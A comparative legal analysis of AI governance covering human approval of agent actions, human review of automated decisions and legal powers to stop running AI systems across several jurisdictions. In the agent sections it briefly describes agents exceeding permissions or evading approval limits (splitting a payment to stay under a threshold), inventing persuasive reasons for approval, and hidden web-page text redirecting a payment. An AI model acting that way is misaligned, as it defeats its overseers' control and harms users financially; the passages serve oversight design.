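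*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is a broader document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its principles include keeping AI under human control at all times and matching safeguards to risk. It grades risk by the use, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of deployment. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

Several of the risks TC260 lists affect approval. An agent with too many permissions can carry out a sensitive operation that nobody authorised. An agent that misunderstands its user's intention may seek approval for a step that looks sensible but serves the wrong goal. An attacker can also mislead an agent by tampering with its stored memory or the data it receives from its tools. TC260 also warns that some models acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get around safeguards, to finish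 a task. An agent that can grant itself permission to pay can make payments without the user's approval, even if it is supposed to ask first.

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is a benchmark that regulators may use when overseeing AI products. Departing from it is not itself illegal, but a firm may later have to explain to an official why it left out a recommended safeguard.

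In May, TC260 also issued *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (TC260-005), which cover AI applications in general. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists them among China's non-mandatory guidance on AI ethics. According to Reuters, a Chinese foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that the country was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, so the balance between guidance and binding rules could change.

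### The European Union: no rule that names agents

The EU AI Act does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was deliberate, because legislators wanted a definition of "AI system" that would not need updating with each new design. That definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes agents.

The human oversight duty depends more on how sensitive the field is than on what the agent can do. An agent that screens CVs and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, like the applicant scorer, while an agent with access to somebody's bank account may not be. Even a tool that ranks CVs but can't send messages may therefore be subject to heavier duties than an assistant that can empty an account.

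The Act can reasonably be read to require prior approval of irreversible actions by high-risk agents, even though it never says so. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to override or reverse the system's output, and an irreversible action can only be overridden before it happens. The article also requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level, and according to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard for that article makes autonomy part of the assessment. A provider whose agent could send a final rejection to the wrong applicant would find it hard to meet these requirements without some kind of approval step.

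There are two good objections to this argument. First, Article 14 explicitly requires two people to confirm a biometric match, so a court could infer that the legislators would have written a general approval rule if they had wanted one. Second, a provider could make approval unnecessary by making the dangerous step impossible, for example by letting the agent draft rejections but giving it no access to email. Baum and colleagues think limits set in advance are arguably a form of oversight under Article 14. If they are right, approval is one of several ways to comply.

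Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents, and that the Commission's help desk for the Act described its own thinking on them as preliminary. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Prior approval would not solve this problem, because the person approving sees a single action and not the gradual change in how the agent chooses its actions. They recommend that providers start by listing all of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A firm would need the same list to decide where to require approval.

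### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, and define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one. The framework addresses prior approval more directly than any other document in the three jurisdictions, but it is voluntary.

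The Singaporean framework leaves most of the detail to the organisation that uses the agent. A University of Hong Kong note, *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), calls this a bottom-up approach and contrasts it with China's top-down guidelines, which set priorities for 19 areas of use, such as energy, healthcare and banking. The bottom-up approach lets an airline and a law firm require human approval for different actions, which is sensible given how different their mistakes would be, but it also lets a careless firm require very little approval.

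### An agent that books a trip

Suppose a consultant in Paris asks an agent to arrange a visit to a client in Milan, and gives it access to a payment card, a calendar and an email account. The agent compares flights, reserves a hotel room with free cancellation, buys a non-refundable ticket for €240, and emails the client to move their meeting back an hour. The table applies each text to these steps. The entries for China are based on the principle that users keep the final decision, and those for Singapore are based on its advice on checkpoints.

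| Step | China's May 2026 guidelines | EU AI Act | Singapore's agentic framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare flights | No approval implied | No approval duty | No approval implied |
| Reserve a refundable room | The ability to cancel may be enough | No approval duty | Left to the organisation |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Approval implied before payment | No approval duty | Approval recommended |
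| Email the client | Unclear whether the user must decide this | No approval duty, though disclosure duties may apply | Approval recommended if the organisation treats the email as high-stakes or irreversible |

Every row of the EU column has the same entry because booking business travel is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and this will still be true once the high-risk duties begin. If the consultant were planning a holiday, there would be no deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes personal use. European payment law gives some protection by requiring the payer's bank to authenticate the customer for most online payments. That rule has exemptions, including one for small sums, and it applies whether or not AI made the booking.

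The email shows how badly the tests for approval fit ordinary work. Moving a meeting by an hour is trivial, and the consultant can write again to move it back, but the client has already read the first message and may have rearranged an afternoon around it. None of the three texts clearly gives the client a say, although the email affects the client at least as much as the consultant.

The flight and the email also depend on each other. The agent should not buy the ticket before the client agrees to the new time, and it can't sensibly propose a time without knowing which flight is available. One request covering both would therefore serve the consultant better than two. The agent can reserve the hotel room while the ticket awaits approval, since cancelling the room costs nothing.

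Delay can also cost money, since the fare may have risen to €310 if the consultant takes three hours to answer. To avoid this, the consultant could tell the agent at the start to buy any suitable ticket under €300. It is debatable whether that instruction counts as prior approval. In China, the user has arguably already made the final decision in general terms. In Singapore, the answer would depend on how the organisation had worded its checkpoint. Baum and colleagues would treat the instruction as a limit set in advance. This is a real form of control, but the consultant never sees the particular ticket and may find out too late that it involves a six-hour stop in Frankfurt.

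### What the approver sees

An approval does little good if the consultant doesn't know what it covers. A button marked "Approve travel plans?" could cover both the non-refundable fare and the email without mentioning either. OWASP recommends showing the plan or its simulated result first, and carrying it out only after the person confirms, according to beckiefang. In one of OWASP's examples, opening a seemingly harmless preview triggers an action in an outside system, so OWASP advises blocking anything that uses the network or changes data while the person is still looking.

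Approval can also fail because of the reviewer. OWASP warns that too many requests can overwhelm reviewers, and that an agent may invent persuasive reasons for an action, which convince the reviewer that approval is justified. Automation bias makes both problems worse. For example, a consultant who has approved forty correct bookings will probably not check the next one carefully.

The approval request may also be false. TC260 lists tampered tool data among the risks of agents, and a hotel's web page could contain hidden text that directs the agent to pay a different account. If the agent writes the request, the consultant may see the hotel's name beside a fraudster's bank details. It would be safer for the payment software to display the amount and recipient directly from the transaction.

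Nannini and colleagues treat restricting an agent's permissions outside the model as a central cybersecurity task for providers. In the Milan example, the payment software would refuse an unapproved transaction whatever the model does. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could teach agents to evade oversight. If the consultant has to approve anything above €250, an agent rewarded for completed trips might learn to split a €600 hotel bill into three payments of €200. Payment software that applied the limit to the whole trip would still require approval.

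## Human review and reversal of individual decisions

Unlike prior approval, human review comes after a decision, such as one to reject an application, refuse a loan or dismiss a worker. Many laws grant this review only if no person really made the original decision, so they must define how much a person has to contribute for a decision to count as human.

The answer determines whether the law covers a decision at all and what a reviewer must do when somebody requests a review. Some laws require little on the first point and a great deal on the second.

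An ordinary job rejection shows how the tests differ. An employer's software scores CVs against a job advertisement. A recruiter opens an application, sees a score of 41 out of 100 beside the CV, and clicks "reject" thirty seconds later. She is free to ignore the score and has had an hour's training on what it means. The software logs the click and the time, but nobody knows whether she read the CV.

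### "Solely" automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. An employer may still decide this way if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the employer relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

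In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of Article 22, under which the recruiter's click would take the rejection outside the article. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic.

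The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

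Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score's influence on a decision can matter more than who enters the decision. If the recruiter rejects nearly everyone who scores below 50 regardless of their CVs, she draws on the score as strongly as the bank did. However, SCHUFA decides for itself how it processes people's data, whereas a supplier of recruiting software usually acts on the employer's instructions. An employer could argue that the judgment covers only scores bought from an independent company. That argument is weak, because accepting it would give applicants less protection whenever the employer ran the scoring itself.

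The EU regulation of July 2026 that postponed the high-risk duties amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission had proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025. The new wording would list the cases in which firms may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the recruiter's involvement would matter as much as it does now.

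### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. A rejection based mostly on a match score is therefore more likely to count as automated, because the score is a form of profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

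At the same time, Britain relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions. Employers no longer need consent, a contract or a specific law to make most of them, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. If the recruiter's thirty-second look is found to be meaningless, a British employer mainly owes the applicant a proper review, while an employer in Paris may have had no right to decide that way at all.

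Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people two rights when a firm uses automated decision-making to reach a decision with a major effect on their interests. They can demand an explanation, and they can refuse a decision made *solely* by automated means. Because "solely" limits only the right to refuse, the rejected applicant could argue for an explanation even if the recruiter was involved enough in the decision to rule out a refusal. The article doesn't specify what should follow a refusal, though presumably a person would have to decide.

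South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has the narrowest wording. Article 37-2, in force since March 2024, covers decisions by a "completely automated" system. People can refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, unless it rests on consent, a contract or a specific law. They can also ask for an explanation. After a valid refusal, the firm must stop applying the decision or have a person redo it. In 2024, the Korean data protection commission explained that a hiring decision is automated if a system alone fails a candidate, but not if a personnel committee with real authority decides and only refers to the system's results. A decision by a single recruiter who has thirty seconds to review the result falls somewhere between these examples.

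### California's two rules

California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, specify what a human reviewer must do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business makes a significant decision without "human involvement". According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it together with anything else relevant to the case, and is free to reach a different result.

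The recruiter has the authority and probably has the knowledge, so the case depends on whether she did the analysis. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that a CV lacks a licence the job requires, but it is hardly enough to compare six years of work history with a two-page job description. The regulations set no minimum time, and an employer will find it easier to prove that a recruiter attended training than that she did the analysis.

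The applicant may get no review even if the recruiter fails the test. A covered business must normally offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. A match score could well fall under this exception. The applicant would keep other rights, including access to information about how the system processed their data, but could not demand to have a person review the CV. Many small employers are outside the regulations because a business must have annual revenue of roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information to be covered.

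The state's other law, Senate Bill 947, covers current workers, so it doesn't apply to the rejected applicant. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) summarizes it as a ban on AI disciplining or firing workers on its own. The law requires more of a human reviewer than the privacy regulations do.

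According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer that "primarily relies" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker must have a person corroborate the output with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, the worker's personnel record, samples of their work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must then tell the worker that it relied mainly on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. Penalties are up to $500 per violation, and only public authorities can enforce the law.

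Amazon's Baltimore warehouse shows why the bill's drafters wanted corroboration as well as a power to override. SmarterArticles recounts a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that its system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the process. Over about a year, the company dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers there for inefficiency, out of about 2,500 workers. A supervisor who could override the system but never did would not satisfy Senate Bill 947, because the reviewer must find separate support for each decision.

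The meaning of "primarily relies" is open to dispute. A manager who reads the worker's file and speaks to colleagues before deciding may no longer be relying primarily on the system, so the duty to corroborate and the accompanying notice requirement might not apply. An employer that takes more care over a decision could therefore owe the worker less information.

### Colorado's presumption of material influence

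In Colorado, coverage depends on the system's influence rather than on whether a person was sufficiently involved. The statute applies if the system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person does most of the work. Under the text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

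The attorney general's rules make coverage easier to establish. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text adopted on 19 November 2026, which was not yet final in early December. If a system produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and subject knowledge to do so. Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps.

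One example in the rules, close to the recruiter's case, describes a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

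In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had offered two versions of the test. One treated a factor as minimal only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. The other exempted any factor that was not substantial, so an employer could avoid the law by showing that other information had mattered much more. The rebuttal evidence that Staney lists resembles the second version but adds time. The first version also mentioned a simpler form of evidence, a record showing that the decision-maker had reached a judgement before seeing the output.

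Businesses wanted a narrower rule. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's and would leave firms with different duties in different states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for objective indicators of meaningful human involvement, such as authority to review relevant information, consider other factors and reject a recommendation. Firms do need to know in advance what will count, but these indicators are all kinds of authority, and the recruiter would meet every one without having read the CV. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, and in October the privacy organisation EPIC joined two of them in calling for these.

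The presumption decides only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated or the rejection was wrong. Enforcement is also uncertain. Staney reports that only the attorney general can enforce the statute and that firms have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney also reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), xAI filed the suit in April 2026 against the statute that this one replaced.

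### Thirty seconds under seven laws

| Law | Human contribution that matters | Does it cover the recruiter's rejection? | Main rights if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | More than a token gesture | Yes if she merely followed the score | Human intervention, comment, contest |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (in force) | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | Yes if her involvement was not meaningful | Information, human intervention, comment, contest |
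| China, Article 24 (in force) | Any that makes the decision not solely automated | Arguably for an explanation; less likely for refusal | Explanation, refusal |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 (in force) | Any real part in the decision | Probably not, unless her click was a formality | Refusal, explanation |
| California privacy regulations (from 1 January 2027) | Understanding, analysis and authority | Yes if any of the three was missing | Opt-out or appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |
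| California Senate Bill 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Corroboration with other information | No, because it covers only discipline and dismissal | None for applicants |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from 1 January 2027, enforcement suspended) | Independent review that the employer can prove | Yes, unless the employer rebuts the presumption | Disclosure, correction of data, human review |

The result depends heavily on what she did in those thirty seconds. If the CV was a single page and she saw at once that the applicant lacked a required forklift licence, she made a real decision, which would probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, its British successor, the Korean act and California's privacy regulations. In Colorado, the presumption would still apply because she had seen the score. The employer could probably rebut it if she had typed "no licence" into the file, but would struggle to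 do so if its only evidence was a log entry showing a click after thirty seconds.

The same human involvement can take a decision outside the European rule but not outside Colorado's. The difference comes more from who must prove the recruiter's involvement than from what the recruiter must do. This difference is partly a matter of practice, because the GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate compliance. A European regulator could ask the employer for much the same evidence as Colorado's attorney general.

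The regulator would first have to learn about the case. Under the GDPR, an employer must tell applicants about automated decision-making when Article 22 applies, but the employer is the first to judge whether it does. If it thinks the recruiter's click is enough human involvement to avoid Article 22, the applicant may never learn that a score played such a part. In Colorado, seeing the score triggers the presumption, and an employer that can't rebut it must write to the applicant within 30 days to explain the system's role. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required the letter to describe the part played by any human reviewers, and to disclose the score itself if it was one of the main reasons for the rejection.

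If the recruiter looked only at the score, the European, British and Californian tests would all treat the decision as automated, though this would be hard to detect. SmarterArticles cites the researcher Ben Wagner, who in 2019 used the term "quasi-automation" for otherwise automatic processes in which people act as a rubber stamp, so that rules written for purely automated decisions fail to apply. A law that relies on the word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person who rubber-stamps decisions. Colorado's presumption removes most of that advantage, but it gives employers a reason to hide scores from recruiters. An employer might let the software discard everyone who scores below 50 before a recruiter opens the file. That shouldn't avoid Colorado's statute, which expressly covers outputs that constrain a decision, and the filter would look fully automated under the other laws.

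### What a later review can still change

Colorado also has the most detailed rules on the review itself. The statute requires a reviewer who is trained for the task and has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as a rejected applicant's CV, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it. Staney reports that the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish within 45, and that AI "may not assist" the reviewer.

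The law therefore demands much more of the reviewer, who must work from the evidence without AI, than of the recruiter, who may spend thirty seconds and use the score. This makes sense if few applicants ask for a review, since the employer saves time on most cases and takes care over the disputed ones, but less sense if applicants don't ask because they assume nothing will change.

An employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law firm Ogletree Deakins asks whether it would be reasonable to reconsider every decision when an employer has rejected hundreds or thousands of applicants, and whether the answer changes when a CV-sorting tool has screened out only fifteen. At twenty minutes a review, fifteen requests would take five hours and a thousand would take more than eight working weeks. If reasonableness depended only on the total cost of the reviews,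 the employers that use automated screening most would have to offer the least review. A sensible reading would consider how many applicants request a review and how much the employer saved by using the tool.

A review may come too late for the applicant to get the job. The explanatory letter may arrive 30 days after the rejection. If the applicant asks for a review the next day and the employer uses all 45 days, the answer comes two and a half months after the decision, when someone else has probably started the job. The statute's section on review does not require the employer to keep the post open. An employer that finds a mistake could invite the applicant to apply for the next vacancy, or correct a wrong date in the CV data to prevent the same error. A wrongly refused loan or closed bank account is easier to fix, because the bank can usually approve the loan or reopen the account later.

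Senate Bill 947 avoids this problem for dismissals by requiring corroboration first. A warehouse worker whose scanner was broken for two days can keep the job if the reviewer checks the maintenance log before anyone acts on the productivity score. The drawback is that the employer must check every such case, including those nobody would have disputed.

### Do reviewers correct the machine's errors?

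All of these laws rely on the person reviewing a decision to notice when the system has got it wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan compared the requirements of 41 policies on government algorithms with research on how people behave. He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight that the policies require, and argued that the policies therefore let agencies justify using faulty systems without fixing them. His evidence predates today's language models, but later experiments have mostly produced similar results.

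In a 2023 randomised crossover study, Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians examine MRI scans of the knee for a torn ligament, both with and without AI advice. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the often quoted finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance, and treats it as a failure of the kind that Article 14 of the AI Act anticipates but can't prevent.

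The figure is a share of the remaining errors, and does not mean that the clinicians accepted nearly half of the AI's mistakes. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without AI to 96.4 per cent with it. Errors therefore fell from about 13 to fewer than 4 in every 100 diagnoses, and automation bias explained between one and two of the errors that remained. Patients would have been better off with the AI, but those whose scans it had misread had less protection from the human check than the overall accuracy suggests.

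People assessing job applicants have less evidence to work from than people reading a scan. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues gave 528 participants CVs for 16 occupations, along with recommendations from a simulated AI. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, the participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, the participants did too, up to 90 per cent of the time. No real job was at stake, so working recruiters might resist biased recommendations more, although having hundreds of applications to get through might make them resist less.

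In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases each to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half received sound advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians didn't accept every error, since their scores would then have fallen much further, but the wrong advice still lowered their accuracy despite their training.

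There is also good evidence on the other side, from real decisions rather than an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had led the system to show some staff the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had also heard the call and could consult other records, so they had something to compare the score with, unlike a recruiter who looks only at the score.

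### Training, time and authority

Better training for reviewers is the remedy usually proposed, and it is worthwhile because a recruiter who mistakes a match score of 41 for a percentile will misuse it even with the best intentions. But its effect on automation bias is doubtful. A 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions do not prevent it. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with that finding, although it had no untrained group and so can't show how much the course helped the physicians.

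Giving reviewers more time is a stronger reply, and Colorado's rules now include it. Reviewing 400 applications takes three hours and twenty minutes at thirty seconds each, but more than 33 hours, most of a working week, at five minutes each. Employers buy the software largely to avoid spending that time. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, observes that firms have always measured how fast recruiters decide, but never how they reach their decisions. More time also does little good if the recruiter spends it looking for reasons to agree with the score.

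Changing the order of events may help more. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation alone did. The participants liked the most effective designs least, which may discourage software firms from offering them. An employer could still hide the match score until the recruiter had recorded a provisional yes or no. The record would also help the employer rebut Colorado's presumption, at least if the recruiter kept to her own view after seeing the score.

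Almost every test requires formal authority, probably because it is the easiest part to write down. Without it, a reviewer who spots an error can't correct it. But hotline staff in Allegheny County sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to override the system, and they still overrode it when the score was wrong. Participants in the hiring experiment were free to disagree and mostly didn't. The difference suggests that reviewers need independent information at least as much as permission. Ogletree Deakins notes that Colorado's August draft strengthened both the reviewer's independence and the power to override. Independence matters in a small firm, where the person who reconsiders a rejection may sit beside the recruiter who made it.

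Green proposes more than improving reviewers. Before putting an algorithm into use, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Colorado's presumption also places the burden on the organisation, but only for individual decisions and only after it has made them. An employer could document a careful review of the one rejection the attorney general asks about without ever testing whether its recruiters notice a wrong score.

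## Stopping a running system under laws in force

A human reviewer can reverse one applicant's rejection, but the program that produced it keeps scoring others. If the program is at fault, somebody has to be able to stop it. Laws in the EU, South Korea, Vietnam, China and California now provide for this, but they differ widely in who may stop what and on what grounds. Several of the EU's rules do not apply yet.

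### Who can stop a high-risk system in the EU

Suppose the applicant scorer starts failing everyone who takes the assessment on a phone. Under the AI Act, the recruiter who supervises it, the employer, the provider and a national authority could each have a part in stopping it.

The recruiter's power comes from Article 14(4)(e), which the European Commission reproduces in its amended form. Supervisors must be able to "intervene in the operation" of a high-risk system, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Because of the first "or", a provider could argue that a way to intervene is enough, without a way to stop the system. That argument would be hard to sustain for a dangerous system, since oversight measures have to match the risk.

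In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects that the Act requires systems to be built with a stop function but does not specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what follows if they stop the system wrongly or too late.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must suspend use of the scorer if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Suspension stops the scorer only at that firm. The employer monitors the system against instructions written by the provider, and Perez notes that the employer gets no independent means of finding risks. After a serious incident, the employer must give immediate notice, first to the provider. The article does not mention suspension at that point, though an incident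 will usually give the employer reason to suspect a risk.

Police generally need permission to search for a particular suspect by using biometric identification on recorded material, such as camera footage. They must request it within 48 hours, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. If the request is refused, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data linked to it. Perez's list of the Act's halting provisions omits this one, perhaps because it ends a single search rather than shutting down the system.

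A provider can stop the scorer for every employer at once. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If a provider found a danger in a fully compliant scorer, it would have to investigate and tell the authorities, but Article 20 alone would not oblige it to switch the scorer off.

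National authorities can fill that gap. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes the ordinary procedure, which starts when an authority has sufficient reason to believe that a system presents a risk. The authority then checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or recall the system. The scorer could therefore keep failing phone users for three weeks after the finding. The article requires a finding of non-compliance before an order, although Perez's supplement summarises it as if a finding of risk were enough.

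Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. Article 83 allows a recall if formal faults, such as missing technical documentation, persist.

Authorities may not press the stop button themselves, but a recall can disable copies already in use, including the scorer while it is running.

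These powers take effect before the duties they enforce. The Future of Life Institute's page on *Article 79* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for the authorities' procedure, and Perez gives the same date for Articles 82 and 83. According to the institute's pages on *Article 26* and *Article 20*, the duties to suspend and to disable start with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 at the earliest. In December 2026, an authority can order a banned social-scoring system off the market, but it cannot yet act against the applicant-scoring system for lacking a stop button.

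### Emergency shutdown in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's main rule for stopping a running system is older than its AI act. It is Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, promulgated on 9 June 2020 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2020). Under the official English translation, reproduced by Perez, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A developer, user or service provider who receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

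South Korea's AI act does not require anyone to build an emergency shutdown function. The minister may publish minimum protective measures that include one and may recommend that firms adopt them. A firm that ignored the recommendation might receive a request it could not carry out, and could plead that as good cause for not complying. The act also provides funding for research into how to implement the function, which suggests that it is not yet a routine feature.

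Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body to exercise it, could work in an emergency. Spreading the power has some merit, since a health ministry will understand a failing hospital system better than a technology ministry would, but two ministries could each wait for the other to act.

Article 40 of the AI act gives the science minister a different power. If an investigation finds that a firm has breached the act, the minister may order it to stop or correct the breach. A firm offering high-impact AI without any human oversight might have to withdraw it until it had appointed someone to oversee it. The minister can't use this power against a system that is dangerous but breaks no rule.

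Vietnam's law sets out more of the duties in advance. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can also require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the firm to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete division of stopping duties among the national instruments surveyed.

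Article 35 of Vietnam's law applies to systems that were already running when the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Firms have until September 2027 to bring them into compliance in healthcare, education and finance, and until March 2027 in other sectors. During this transition, the authority may have such a system suspended or terminated if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. This power appears to end with the transition. After that, the authority would have Article 12, which requires a serious incident. Vietnam's authorities may therefore have a broader power to prevent harm during the transition than after it.

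### Suspended services in China, revoked licences in California

China's rules concern a service's output more than the system's behavior. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and report to the authorities. The provider must also correct the cause, for instance by training the model further. Article 21 lets regulators order the provider to suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

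China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the relevant records. Under Article 30, regulators can suspend new registrations and, if a provider refuses to make corrections, order the service to stop. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms people's lives or health. The service must also end promptly when a user asks to leave.

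California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, requires a system to be stopped in much narrower circumstances. Generative AI systems must be able to mark their output as AI-made. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified a system so that it can no longer mark its output, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The attorney general, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue a licensee who keeps using it. Under this rule, an image generator that caused some other kind of harm could keep running as long as it could still mark its output.

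| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | What stops | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | Provider builds the stop; supervisor uses it | None stated | The running system | Not yet applicable |
| EU, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to think that instructed use presents a risk | The deployer's own use | Not yet applicable |
| EU, Article 20 | Provider | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | The system, for all deployers if necessary | Not yet applicable |
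| EU, Articles 79 and 83 | National authority | Finding of a breach, or a persistent formal fault | Supply, and use if recalled | Applicable |
| EU, Article 82 | National authority | Risk despite compliance | Whatever removes the risk | Applicable |
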